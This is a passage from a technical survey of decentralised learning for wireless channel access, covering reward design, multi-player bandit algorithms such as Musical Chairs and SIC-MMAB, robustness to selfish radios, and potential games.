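In DLMA, every learning node earns 1 whenever any node's packet gets through, so selfish rewards did not cause its failures. Yu and colleagues tested three learning nodes alongside two ALOHA nodes and a node that followed a fixed timetable. Total throughput was nearly optimal, but one learning node took all the slots that the timetable left free, and the other two learning nodes and both ALOHA nodes got nothing through. A silent learning node earns as much from these packets as the node sending them, so it has no incentive to compete for slots.

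The collapse in larger networks probably has another cause. A node's action changes the common reward only if at most one other node transmits. If each node transmits half of the time, this happens in 31% of slots with five nodes, but only about once in 26,000 slots with 20. A node in the larger network therefore learns almost nothing about its own effect, even over a run of 30,000 slots.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* (2025) identifies a similar risk for Wi-Fi access points that share a common reward, even when the reward gives more credit for successes by access points with low recent throughput. Well-placed access points might take turns transmitting at full power while badly placed ones never transmit, and all of them would still receive a satisfactory reward. The method therefore also penalises each access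 point for collisions, in proportion to the power it used.

A common reward can also include fairness. *Semi-Contention-Free Access in IoT NOMA Networks* (2026) multiplies the number of delivered packets by Jain's fairness index. If four groups of devices deliver 4, 4, 0 and 0 packets, the total is 8 but the reward is 4. Deliveries of 2, 2, 2 and 1 give a smaller total of 7 but a higher reward of 6.6. To compute this reward, some device must count every group's packets.

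### Why selfish links use full power

Power control has a simpler conflict, because a link's rate rises with its own power whatever the others do. If the reward is the link's own throughput, with no penalty for using power, full power is always best for that link. Wilhelmi and colleagues note in their work on selfish bandits that devices typically already use maximum power by default, even when the receiver is close.

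In the earlier example of two links with half of each signal leaking into the other receiver, the price of anarchy is 1.22. Both links would gain by taking turns, each averaging 1.73 bits per second per hertz instead of 1.42. The loss is larger when interference is stronger relative to noise. With full leakage and a hundredth of the noise, one link alone carries 9.97 and two at full power carry 2.00 in total, so the price of anarchy is about 5. In the earlier four-network grid with throughput swings, the price of anarchy is at least 1.26.

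Leshem and Zehavi (2009), in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*, examine two links that choose how to divide their power between two bands. Each link can keep to its own band or spread its power across both to maximise its own rate. When the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, their formulas give the following rates in bits per sample.

| Leakage | Both keep to their own band | Both spread | Spreads alone | Keeps to its band while the other spreads |
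|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 2.12 | 2.20 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.28 | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 1.73 | 1.49 |

At a leakage of 0.1, selfishness does no harm, because spreading is best for both links. At 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each link gains by spreading, whatever the other does, but when both spread, both end up worse off than if they had kept to their own bands. At 0.9, a link gains less than 0.002 by spreading alone, and it does better to stay in its own band if the other link spreads. Leshem and Zehavi classify this case as a game of chicken. Whether selfish rewards need correcting therefore depends on how strong the interference is.

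### Selfish and network-aware rewards compared

*Potential and Pitfalls of Multi-Armed Bandits for Decentralized Spatial Reuse in WLANs* (Wilhelmi, Barrachina-Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) compared two rewards for Wi-Fi networks. Each network used Thompson sampling to choose its channel, power and sensitivity threshold, the signal level above which it treats the channel as busy. The selfish reward was the network's own throughput, as a share of what it would get without neighbours. The network-aware reward was the lowest throughput among all overlapping networks, also scaled, and maximising it is known as max-min fairness.

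The difference was greatest when two networks had unequal positions. With selfish rewards, the better-placed network reached its highest possible throughput and the other starved, because none of its settings could protect it. With the max-min reward, the better-placed network lost some throughput and the pair reached the best max-min result. In a symmetric grid of four networks with little interference, both rewards led every network to the best settings.

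Neither reward worked when the four networks' receivers were exposed to strong interference. The best result required all four to use the lowest power and the least sensitive threshold. A network that tried this alone suffered interference from the others' strong signals, so the setting appeared to perform poorly. Like the agents in the climbing game, the networks would all have benefited from a joint action that none of them could discover alone.

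Wilhelmi and colleagues then simulated 50 random layouts with two to eight networks, which learned for 500 rounds. Selfish learning gave higher average throughput than a fixed setup in which every network used full power on the same channel. In dense layouts, it also gave higher average throughput and a higher average Jain's index than the max-min reward. The max-min reward can make every network accept a large loss to help one that has little prospect of improving. It is most useful where a strong network can help a weak one with only a modest loss to itself.

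Each network must also know its neighbours' throughput. Wilhelmi and colleagues assumed that networks could estimate this perfectly by listening, but they expect real estimates to be inaccurate. It is also unclear which networks should count as neighbours. In one layout, two networks did not interfere, but one had a poor link to its own receiver. When the other included that network's throughput in its reward, it kept switching between good and bad settings because nothing it did could raise the minimum throughput. In another layout, two outer networks starved the one between them, although neither alone interfered strongly enough to count as its neighbour. The middle network recovered only when the reward covered all three, and total throughput fell.

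### What sharing rewards costs

A network-aware objective can require a lot of coordination. In the fairness version of DLMA, Yu and colleagues put a gateway in charge of all the learning nodes. The gateway estimates future throughput separately for those nodes as a group and for each outside node, then decides whether a learning node should transmit by maximising a fairness formula. The formula can be set to favour total throughput, the worst-off node or a compromise. When a learning node should transmit, the gateway picks the nodes in turn and notifies them over a control channel. This prevents one learning node from starving the others, but the nodes no longer decide for themselves when to transmit.

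Designers can limit much of the exchange to training. In *IRIS* (2026), a method for devices that transmit to satellites, the devices need the common part of the reward only during training. Each device also has an individual reward, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the channel idle while it has packets waiting. A silent device receives a further penalty if the device that transmitted successfully had waited less time than it had. After training, each device decides from its own observations. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025) removes the central critic from training too, and its method still reduces collisions almost to zero and narrows the gaps in throughput and delay.

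A reward that each device computes from local data requires no reports. *Foundation Model-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Random Access Network Optimization* (2026) defines its fairness rewards this way. However, applying a fairness formula to a radio's own throughput does not restrain the radio if it maximises only its own reward. The users with logarithmic utility studied by Canzian and colleagues already have such a formula, and they still gain by always transmitting. The radios have to learn to raise the sum of rewards across the network, which requires some exchange of information while they learn.

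Ensuring that networks can trust each other is harder. A network that understates its throughput can lead neighbours with a max-min reward to back off further than they should. Collision and waiting penalties have a similar weakness, because they exist only in software that the manufacturer or owner controls. If one radio ignores collisions and always transmits, radios that learn from a collision penalty alone will fall silent. Some algorithms for several channels can resist such strategic radios, but on a single channel someone usually has to penalise radios that overuse it.

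Canzian and colleagues compare two ways to do this. With pricing, a user pays in proportion to its transmission probability p. If each of N identical users values throughput T at θ ln T, a price of Nθ per unit of probability leads each to choose p = 1/N and pay θ. The users then share the channel efficiently, but the payments leave them worse off than if they had cooperated, and the operator must know N and θ. With intervention, a device monitors the users and interferes with those who transmit too often. If it measures their behaviour perfectly, the threat of interference is enough to make the users reach the best total value without payments.

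Measurement errors make intervention less effective as the number of users grows. If both the designer and the users know about the errors, intervention outperforms pricing up to a certain number of users, beyond which pricing is better. Either scheme works only if a device can tell which user is transmitting and how often, and if users cannot avoid the payment or the interference.

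## Choosing different channels without communicating

Radios on a single channel can at best take turns, but if there are at least as many channels as radios, each radio can have its own. The standard model of radios searching for such an arrangement without exchanging messages is the *multi-player bandit*, which is the collision model with channels of unequal quality. M radios choose among K channels, where M is at most K, and a radio that is alone on channel k delivers its packet with an initially unknown probability $\mu_k$.

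A planner who knew the probabilities would put the radios on the M best channels. The regret after T slots is the shortfall from this benchmark:

$$R(T) = T\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mu_{(k)} - \mathbb{E}[\text{packets delivered}],$$

where $\mu_{(k)}$ is the k-th highest probability. For example, two radios with three channels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 could deliver 1.4 packets per slot, or 7,000 in 5,000 slots. Even a central learner has to lose some packets while it finds the best channels, but in the long run only about 1.09 ln T here, which is nine packets in 5,000 slots.

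### What a missing acknowledgement means

How close the radios can get to this figure depends on what they observe. *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2017) distinguishes three levels of feedback.

| Feedback | What a radio learns in each slot | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and collision | Whether the channel was usable, and whether another radio chose it | Mostly in theory |
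| Sensing, then collision | Whether the channel was usable and, if so, whether its packet collided | Radios that listen for a licensed user before they transmit |
| Reward only | Whether its packet was acknowledged | Simple devices on networks such as LoRaWAN, a low-power standard for sensors |

Many algorithms assume a fourth level, collision sensing, in which a radio sees its reward and whether it collided.

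Reward-only feedback is the hardest to learn from, because it leaves the ambiguity that misled the optimistic learners. Suppose 45% of a radio's packets get through. The channel may be mediocre, in which case the radio should look for a better one. Or the channel may be very good, with a success probability of 0.9, but another radio uses it at random in half of the slots, in which case only one of the two radios should leave. Collecting more data doesn't help the radio tell these cases apart, because the success rate is 45% in both.

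### Radios that become identical by chance

The simplest approach is to ignore the difference. In Selfish, a method that Besson and Kaufmann examined, each radio treats its acknowledgements as if it were alone and runs a standard single-user algorithm from the upper confidence bound (UCB) family. For each channel, the radio computes the index

$$\frac{S}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{2n}},$$

where n is the number of times it has tried the channel, S the number of packets that got through and t the current slot. It then transmits on the channel with the highest index. The second term favours channels that the radio has rarely tried. Collisions lower the first term, which tends to push the radios apart.

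Selfish usually works well. With six radios and nine channels, it had lower regret than an older algorithm whose radios could sense the channel and knew M. Besson and Kaufmann ran it 1,000 times on the three channels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, using a refined index called kl-UCB. In 17 runs with two radios and 11 with three, however, the radios lost at least 5,000 packets in 5,000 slots.

This can happen with two radios and two channels whose success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. In the first slot the radios choose at random, and half of the time they choose different channels. If they do, they swap in the second slot, because each tries the channel it has not used yet. Quite likely, both have then succeeded on the good channel and failed on the bad one. If so, their records are the same and they collide in every slot from then on, like the identical Q-learners that switched channels together.

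The probability of reaching this trap within two slots is

$$\tfrac12\,\mu_1^2(1-\mu_2)^2 + \tfrac12\,\mu_2^2(1-\mu_1)^2,$$

or 32.8% for these two channels. With the plain UCB index, Besson and Kaufmann counted 325 failures in 1,000 simulated runs. They could not prove that the radios stay together forever. According to Boursier and Perchet, a later proof establishes that the regret grows in proportion to time, but only for machines that calculate with infinite precision.

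Failures become rarer and easier to miss with more channels and radios, because two histories can differ in more ways. If 1.7% of runs lose all 1.4 packets per slot, the average loss rises by only 0.024 packets per slot, and a plot of average regret can still look logarithmic. Besson and Kaufmann found the problem by looking at the distribution over runs.

Trinh and Combes (2021), in *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits*, proposed a small fix. In slot t, each radio adds private random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/t, to every index. Two radios with the same record can then make different choices. On the channels of 0.9 and 0.1, nearly 200 of 500 runs failed without the noise and none failed with it.

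The noise shrinks quickly, but it probably remains large enough to separate radios that are stuck. Two radios that keep colliding alternate between channels with nearly equal indices, and with kl-UCB the gap between those indices shrinks faster than the noise, roughly as $\ln t/t^2$. Trinh and Combes proved that the noise does no lasting harm to a radio on its own, but they have no regret bound for several radios. In their simulations, the repaired method beat algorithms that do have such bounds, in one case with 1/200 of the regret. It did worse when all channels were equally good, but a tiny difference between the channels was enough to put it ahead again.

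### Musical Chairs

Radios that can detect their collisions can divide the channels among themselves with a provable guarantee. *Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) presents a three-stage method for this, called Musical Chairs.

In the first stage, every radio picks a channel uniformly at random in each slot. It averages its rewards from slots without a collision, which gives it a ranking of the channels, and it counts its collisions. A radio avoids a collision only if each of the other M − 1 radios picks one of the K − 1 other channels, so the chance of a collision is

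$$1 - \left(1-\frac1K\right)^{M-1}.$$

With four channels and three radios this is $1 - 0.75^2 = 0.4375$. A radio that sees a collision rate of $\hat c$ can solve for the number of radios:

$$\hat M = 1 + \frac{\ln(1-\hat c)}{\ln(1-1/K)},$$

rounded to the nearest whole number. With four channels, any observed rate between 35.1% and 51.3% gives the correct answer of three.

In the second stage, each radio picks at random among the M best channels until it has a slot without a collision. In the third, it stays on that channel permanently, even if others collide with it later, because those radios are still searching and will move on. For three radios and three good channels, the second stage takes 3.75 slots on average.

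Nearly all the regret comes from the first stage. Rosenski and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected regret is at most $T_0 M + 2e^2M^2$, where $T_0$ is the length of that stage. This bound does not grow with T, but $T_0$ depends on the gap between the M-th best channel and the next one, and the radios need a lower bound on that gap beforehand. With four channels, a gap just above 0.1 and a 1% risk of a wrong ranking, the formula gives about 56,000 slots of random transmission, or nearly a minute at one millisecond per slot. Counting the radios takes less than a tenth as many slots.

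Besson and Kaufmann found the method hard to tune, and it performed poorly in their tests even when they supplied the exact gap. Their own algorithm, MCTopM, does not need the gap. Each radio keeps a list of the M channels with the highest UCB indices, settles on one of them as in Musical Chairs, and moves only when that channel drops off the list. MCTopM's regret grows logarithmically, but the radios must know M and be able to sense whether a channel is usable.

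Musical Chairs can also leave radios with permanently unequal throughput. In the three-channel example, one radio ends up with 0.9 packets per slot and the other with 0.5. If each radio has a known position in an agreed order, the radios can take turns on the good channels instead.

### Collisions as messages

Radios that can detect collisions can also use them to communicate. Boursier and Perchet developed this idea in their SIC-MMAB algorithm. It first runs a version of Musical Chairs to give each radio a number and an estimate of M. Each radio can then work out which slots are reserved for a message from radio i to radio j. In those slots, j stays on its own channel, and i joins it to send a 1 or stays away to send a 0. To report an estimate of 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, radio i collides with j, stays away, and collides again. The pair loses at most four packets in sending this message.

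The radios alternate between exploring channels on a collision-free timetable and exchanging their averages. They then drop channels that are clearly too poor and keep those clearly good enough. Each exploration phase is twice as long as the one before, so messages become rarer.

Boursier and Perchet explain that decentralised learning multiplies the unavoidable regret by M only if the radios make no use of collisions. Researchers had expected this increase in all cases, because every radio would have to explore every channel for itself. SIC-MMAB matches the regret of a central learner up to a constant factor, and a later algorithm, DPE1, matches it exactly in the long run. In DPE1, one leader does all the exploring and signals to the others when the set of best channels changes.

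This lowers the leader's own throughput. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among the radios again. In its algorithm, SynCD, each radio's regret grows like (K/M) log T, compared with K log T for the leader in DPE1. The radios exchange estimates only once they have become noticeably more precise, and they send just the change since the last message. Communication grows as log log T, which is close to constant.

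With reward-only feedback, each bit takes many more packets to communicate. On a channel with a success probability of 0.1, a single failure is almost no evidence that someone joined it. To keep the risk of a misread bit below one in a million, the receiver has to wait for 132 failures in a row. With a success probability of 0.9, six are enough. In the 2022 algorithm by Huang and colleagues, described by Boursier and Perchet, the radios therefore agree on one good channel first and send all messages there. The communication still takes on the order of $KM^2 \log T$ packets, multiplied by a factor that grows as the gap between channels narrows.

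Boursier and Perchet themselves doubt that these algorithms suit real networks. The messages add little overhead relative to a very long run, but a lot when there are many radios and channels or when the channels are hard to tell apart.

### When a channel suits some radios better than others

A nearby transmitter or a wall may spoil a channel for one radio but not for another. The radios then have to find the best set of channels and which radio should use each one. Suppose two radios have the following success probabilities.

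| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Radio A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Radio B | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If A is on channel 1 and B is on channel 2, together they deliver 0.3 packets per slot. Swapping would raise this to 1.0, but B would lose half of its throughput, so it would reject the swap. The first arrangement is a *stable matching*, meaning that no radio prefers a free channel and no two radios would both accept a swap. Several algorithms reach a stable matching by having one radio at a time propose swaps, first to the radio on its highest-ranked channel. The total throughput of a stable matching can be far below the optimum, as it is here.

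To find the best total without exchanging values, Bistritz and Leshem designed a procedure called Game of Thrones, which adapts a trial-and-error rule from game theory. The radios first estimate their own success probabilities. Each radio is then either content or discontent. A content radio nearly always repeats its channel and very occasionally tries another. A discontent radio picks at random. A content radio that repeats its channel without a collision stays content. In every other case, the radio becomes content with its latest channel with probability

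$$\frac{u}{u_{\max}}\;\varepsilon^{\,u_{\max}-u},$$

where u is its estimated success probability there, or 0 after a collision, $u_{\max}$ is its highest estimate for any channel, and ε is a small number.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and both radios are discontent and happen to pick different channels. If A is on channel 2 and B on channel 1, A is certain to become content and B does so with probability 0.32. If A is on channel 1 and B on channel 2, B is certain to become content, but A does so with probability 0.003. Both radios are therefore over 100 times as likely to become content in the first arrangement, which is the better one.

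This works in general because the probabilities multiply when several radios become content together, so their exponents add up to the sum of all the $u_{\max}$ minus the total value of the arrangement. As ε shrinks, the arrangement with the highest total value becomes by far the most likely, although no radio knows the others' values. Each radio then keeps the channel on which it was content most often, and the radios repeat the process in increasingly long rounds.

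Boursier and Perchet report that the regret grows only slightly faster than log T. But the process has to visit its arrangements in the right proportions, which can take a very long time, and a good choice of ε depends on how much better the best arrangement is than the second best. If collisions are visible, players can instead send their estimates as bits and let a leader calculate the best matching. The BEACON algorithm does this, and its regret is close to that of a standard central algorithm.

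### Channels that change arbitrarily

All these methods rely on fixed success probabilities. In the adversarial version of the problem, an opponent sets each channel's reward in every slot to any value between 0 and 1. An *oblivious* opponent must set all the rewards before the radios start. The benchmark is the best fixed set of M channels in hindsight.

When radios observe only their rewards, such an opponent can disrupt communication by setting rewards to zero, which looks exactly like a collision. Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke still found algorithms whose regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, grows as $T^{1-1/(2M)}$ for M radios, or $T^{3/4}$ for two. They conjectured that two radios without shared random numbers could not do better than $T^{2/3}$.

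In October 2026 Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, refuted the conjecture. For any M smaller than K, Gan's strategy has expected regret of

$$O\!\left(M^{3/2}\sqrt{KT}\,\log^2(KMT)\right)$$

against every oblivious opponent. The radios get no collision information, share no random numbers and have no separate way to communicate. Over a million slots, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The dependence on K and T is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, since even a central learner's regret grows as $\sqrt{MKT}$. Gan also published a computer-checked version of the proof.

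The radios in Gan's strategy communicate through deliberate collisions. While the receiver listens on a channel, the sender randomly selects some of its message bits and computes their parity, which is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. The sender joins the receiver's channel if the parity is 0 and stays away if it is 1, although a further random bit sometimes reverses this rule. If the receiver gets a positive reward, the sender must have stayed away, so the receiver has one reliable equation about the message. If it gets no reward, it ignores the slot. With enough equations, it can solve for the whole message.

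The opponent can delay the message indefinitely by setting rewards to zero, but those zeros also reduce the benchmark's reward. If g channels have a positive reward in a slot, the radios lose at most g by communicating in that slot, because even the best fixed set could earn no more. The receiver gains an equation with probability at least g/(8MK), so the expected loss per equation is at most 8MK, however the opponent arranges its zeros. With three radios and four channels, this is 96 units of reward. If the opponent sets every reward to zero, the receiver gains no equation, but the radios lose nothing by waiting.

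The remaining problem is to keep the number of messages small. The $T^{2/3}$ conjecture had seemed plausible because a single learner that is penalized for every switch between options cannot do better than that rate, and here changes in the joint assignment require communication. Gan avoids most of this communication by giving the radios different roles. One of them, the coordinator, explores by choosing a new channel in every slot, which it can do without telling anyone. The other radios change channels only on the order of $\sqrt{MT/K}$ times, and the coordinator tells each one which channel to move to.

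The sender and receiver must also use the same random selections to compute the parities. All radios therefore hold a public table of random schedules, which the opponent may read. After the opponent has fixed the rewards, the coordinator secretly picks a row, and the other radios infer it from the pattern of their own rewards. This first step accounts for the largest term in the bound.

The theorem assumes that each radio has its own label, that the radios share a clock, and that they know M, K and T in advance. It also assumes an oblivious opponent, meaning one that can't react to the radios' choices. If the opponent can react, regret grows in proportion to time for any strategy without shared random numbers, even with two radios, three channels and visible collisions.

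The result settles what is possible in principle but does not provide a usable protocol. The number of entries in the table grows roughly as $T^{9/2}$, which is on the order of 10²⁷ for a million slots. With three radios and four channels, the guarantee is also uninformative until about 7.4 million slots, even if its unspecified constant is only 1, because the bound exceeds the total reward available before then. Gan leaves open whether the table can be made small and whether the strategy can work without labels or a known horizon.

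### Radios that arrive, leave and sleep

Real networks rarely have a fixed set of radios that start together. In Musical Chairs, a radio that has settled stays on its channel even when a better one becomes free, and a newcomer's random search disturbs the settled radios. Rosenski and colleagues address this by restarting the algorithm at regular intervals. The regret then grows as $\sqrt{xT}$, where x is a limit on the total number of arrivals and departures. If radios come and go at a steady rate, x is proportional to T, so the bound also grows in proportion to T. The method also needs a shared clock and requires that no radios arrive or leave during a learning stage.

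*Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, an algorithm that needs no shared clock and lets radios arrive and leave at any time. Each radio keeps a list of channels that others have probably taken, adding a channel after many collisions there, and explores the rest at random. When one of the remaining channels is clearly the best and appears to be free, the radio settles on it. It then occasionally tests the listed channels and resumes exploring if one that might be better has become free.

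The regret grows as $\sqrt{T\log T} + \log T/\Delta^2$, where Δ is the smallest gap between any two channels. The first term comes from the occasional tests. The radios still have to see their collisions and know T, and the number of active radios can't exceed half the number of channels. The radios can also be slow to notice a departure. With ten channels, at most five active radios and a million slots, a settled radio needs 1,119 successful tests before it removes a channel from its list. If it has four channels to test, this takes about 90,000 slots, or a minute and a half at one millisecond per slot.

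The repaired version of Selfish has no guarantee in this setting but did well in simulations. Trinh and Combes had radios arrive at random on ten channels, on average once every 1,000 or 10,000 slots, and stay for an average of 500 to 10,000 slots. The method achieved 91–97% of what an all-knowing planner would have, compared with 69–90% for Musical Chairs. It needs no shared timetable that a newcomer could disrupt, and most newcomers arrive when the other radios have already settled on channels.

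Many sensors are also asleep most of the time. In Europe, devices in the 868 MHz band may transmit for at most 1% of the time, so when a radio sends bits by colliding, usually no other device is listening. Zhou and colleagues give an algorithm with logarithmic regret for devices that wake at regular intervals. For devices that wake at random, Boursier and Perchet describe centralised algorithms with good guarantees and list decentralised versions as an open problem.

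There is little evidence from operating networks. In a LoRaWAN network in Rennes, France, Moy and Besson had one device use a UCB algorithm to choose among three channels. After 129 transmissions, its success rate was twice that of devices choosing at random. This suggests that a device can learn amid background traffic, but a test with one learning device cannot show whether several would coordinate.

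### When a collision destroys only part of the data

In the interference model, where radios on the same channel may slow each other down without blocking each other completely, sharing a channel sometimes delivers more packets in total than spreading out. Suppose a radio alone on channel 1 delivers 0.9 packets per slot, two radios on channel 1 deliver 0.6 each, and a radio alone on channel 2 delivers 0.2. Two radios then deliver 1.2 packets per slot if they share channel 1, but only 1.1 if they separate. There may also be more radios than channels, in which case some have to share.

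A radio now has to learn how good each channel is for every possible number of users, usually without knowing how many are present. Boursier and Perchet describe two ways to do this. One is to sort the rewards from a channel into clusters, one for each number of users, which works only if the rewards have almost no noise. The other is to number the radios in advance so they can test each channel with one user, then two, and so on. A version of the Game of Thrones algorithm then finds the best allocation.

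### Radios that break the rules

An owner may also program a radio to act selfishly. Defences against jammers, which try to do as much damage as possible, can make this worse. If radios abandon any jammed channel, a selfish radio can pose as a jammer on the best channel and soon have it to itself.

Boursier and Perchet (2020) proved in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* that with reward-only feedback, no algorithm can rule this out and still perform well. Suppose two radios share the channels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and radio A ignores the common algorithm and always transmits on the best one. Radio B never gets a packet through there, which is what it would observe if it were alone and the channel were dead. An algorithm with low regret has to make B leave a dead channel, so B leaves this one too. A then averages 0.9 packets per slot, compared with 0.7 if the radios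 took turns on the two best channels. The proof assumes that A knows which channel is best. If the best channel is at least K times as good as the second best, a similar result holds for a radio that commits to a random channel.

When radios value channels differently, even full feedback is not enough to guarantee the best arrangement, because no radio can check another's values. In the stable matching example, the best arrangement gives channel 2 to A. Suppose B behaves as if channel 2 were worth 1 to it and channel 1 were worth 0. An algorithm that maximises total throughput based on these values then gives channel 2 to B. B's throughput doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the true total falls from 1.0 to 0.3.

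Boursier and Perchet therefore use a more modest benchmark, in which the radios choose their channels one after another in random order. A radio gains nothing by lying, since it does best to take the free channel it values most when its turn comes. In the example, this gives an average total of 0.65. Their algorithm approaches this benchmark, but it resists selfish radios only if all the radios value each channel similarly.

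Algorithms robust to cheating do exist when all radios value the channels equally and get more feedback. If radios can sense a channel's quality before transmitting, they can use an algorithm that rotates them over the M best channels, and a cheating radio's gain then grows at most as log T. If the initial assignment were permanent instead, a radio would have much to gain by cheating.

If the radios can detect collisions, they can even keep exchanging messages. A cheat can turn a 0 into a 1 by causing a collision, but not a 1 into a 0. The receiver therefore repeats every message back to the sender, which compares it with the original and detects any tampering as an extra 1. To guard against false reports, two leaders collect everyone's estimates, discard the highest and lowest for each channel, and check that their results agree.

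When the radios detect tampering, they all start transmitting at random, more often on the better channels, and never stop. They punish everyone because they cannot identify the cheat. With these transmission probabilities, no radio can get more than $(1-1/K)^{M-1}$ of its former average throughput, provided that the radios have estimated the channels accurately. With four channels and three radios, a cheat loses at least 44% of its throughput. The threat works only while the set of radios is fixed, because a newcomer transmitting during a message also turns a 0 into a 1 and would trigger the same punishment.

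## Games whose structure guarantees convergence

Channel-splitting algorithms work because every radio follows the same protocol. In some games, the radios need no common protocol, because any sequence of selfish improvements eventually ends.

### Why one-at-a-time improvement must end

In a congestion game, agents pick resources from a common list, and what an agent earns from a resource depends only on how many agents use it. Suppose each radio picks one channel, $n_j$ radios are on channel j, and each of k radios sharing channel j earns $h_j(k)$. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that the function

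$$\phi = \sum_j \sum_{k=1}^{n_j} h_j(k)$$

changes by exactly what a moving radio gains. A radio that leaves channel j removes the last term of that channel's sum, $h_j(n_j)$, which was its old reward. On its new channel l it adds the term $h_l(n_l+1)$, which is its new reward.

If one radio moves at a time, and only when it gains, φ rises with every move, so the radios can never return to an earlier joint action. There are finitely many joint actions, so the moves must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no radio can gain by moving alone.

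Suppose three radios choose between a channel of rate 6 and one of rate 3, and the radios on a channel share its rate equally.

| Radios on the fast and slow channels | Rate of each radio | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 2 | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 |
| 2 and 1 | 3 on both channels | 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 on the fast channel, 1.5 on the slow one | 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 10.5 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 | 3 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.5 |

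If all three radios start on the fast channel, the first to leave raises its rate from 2 to 3, and φ rises from 11 to 12. No radio can gain by moving after that. Convergence is also quick here, because φ depends only on how many radios are on each channel. Ten radios can spread over three channels in 66 ways, so they make at most 65 moves from any start.

The argument fails if several radios move at once. From the first row, all three radios could see a rate of 3 on the empty channel, move there together and end up with a rate of 1 each. *A Potential Game for Power and Frequency Allocation in Large-Scale Wireless Networks* (2012) reports that convergence holds for round-robin, random and asynchronous updates, but not for arbitrary timing. It also states that the starting point generally determines which equilibrium the agents reach.

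### Exact and ordinal potentials

Potential games extend this idea beyond congestion. In Yamamoto (2015), *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks*, a game has an exact potential φ if, for every agent i and every change of its action from $a_i$ to $a_i'$,

$$u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = \phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \phi(a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is agent i's reward and $a_{-i}$ the other agents' actions. With a weighted potential, each agent's gain is a fixed positive multiple of the change in φ. An ordinal potential only has to rise when the mover gains, fall when it loses and stay level otherwise. Any of these is enough for one-at-a-time improvement to end when the actions are finite.

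A game has an exact potential if and only if each agent's reward is the sum of a part common to all agents and a part that the agent's own actions cannot affect. Each agent therefore has the same incentives as in a common-reward game. This is why agents converge in potential games, and also why they can get stuck at a poor equilibrium, as the transmitter and receiver did on the slower channel.

### Which wireless games have a potential

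Equal sharing gives Rosenthal's exact potential when a channel offers every user the same rate, but there is no exact potential if rates depend on the user. Suppose radio A would get a rate of 6 alone on channel 1 and 3 alone on channel 2, while radio B would get 2 and 1. If both start on channel 1 and switch channels in the order A, B, A, B, they end up back where they started. The changes in rate for the radio that moves at each step add up to 3, but an exact potential would require them to add up to zero.

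Logarithms repair this. If radio i gets $r_{ij}/n_j$ on channel j, the logarithm of its rate is $\ln r_{ij} - \ln n_j$, and

$$\sum_i \ln r_{i,a_i} - \sum_j \ln(n_j!)$$

is an exact potential for the logarithms. Since a higher logarithm means a higher rate, it is an ordinal potential for the rates themselves. In general, no such repair exists if the same crowding cuts different users' rates by different factors.

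A similar argument covers users who dislike an unsteady rate. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Spectrum Access in Time-varying Environment*, use the effective capacity $-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta x}]$ as the reward, where x is the number of packets sent in a slot and θ measures how much delay matters. At θ = 1, a steady 2 packets per slot are worth 2, but an even chance of 0 or 4 is worth only 0.67. Xu and colleagues prove that channel choice with this reward has an ordinal potential. Under idealised CSMA, one of the k users on a channel wins each slot. The reward then rises with q/k, where q depends only on the user and the channel, so taking logarithms gives the potential as before.

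Suppose instead that radios try to minimise the interference they receive, and that all transmit at power P. Let $G_{ij}$ be the gain from transmitter j to receiver i. If $G_{ij} = G_{ji}$, minus half the total interference is an exact potential, because a radio that reduces its own interference by some amount reduces everyone else's by the same amount in total. Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for access points that interfere with each other directly, or for compact clusters of devices when the clusters are far apart. If gains are symmetric but powers differ, the game still has a weighted potential.

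Separate transmitter–receiver pairs usually have asymmetric gains. Yamamoto gives an example with three pairs and two channels, in which pair 1 suffers most from pair 3, pair 2 from pair 1, and pair 3 from pair 2. Suppose the strong gains are 0.5, the weak ones 0.1 and the powers 1, with pairs 1 and 2 starting on channel 1 and pair 3 on channel 2. Pair 2 benefits from switching channels, after which pair 3 benefits from switching, and then pair 1. If they switch once more in the same order, all three return to their original channels. Each of the six moves cuts the mover's interference by 0.4, so a potential would have to be 2.4 higher at the same joint action, which is impossible. The game also has no equilibrium without randomisation.

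Power control keeps a potential if all transmitters send to one receiver. Transmitter i's rate, in natural units, is then

$$\ln\Bigl(\sigma^2 + \sum_j g_j p_j\Bigr) - \ln\Bigl(\sigma^2 + \sum_{j\ne i} g_j p_j\Bigr).$$

The first logarithm is the same for everyone, and transmitter i cannot affect the second, so the first is an exact potential. *Equilibria of Channel Selection Games in Parallel Multiple Access Channel* (2011) uses such a potential both when transmitters each pick one channel and when they divide their power among several. In the first case, there may be several equilibria without randomisation, according to *On the Fictitious Play and Channel Selection Games* (2010).

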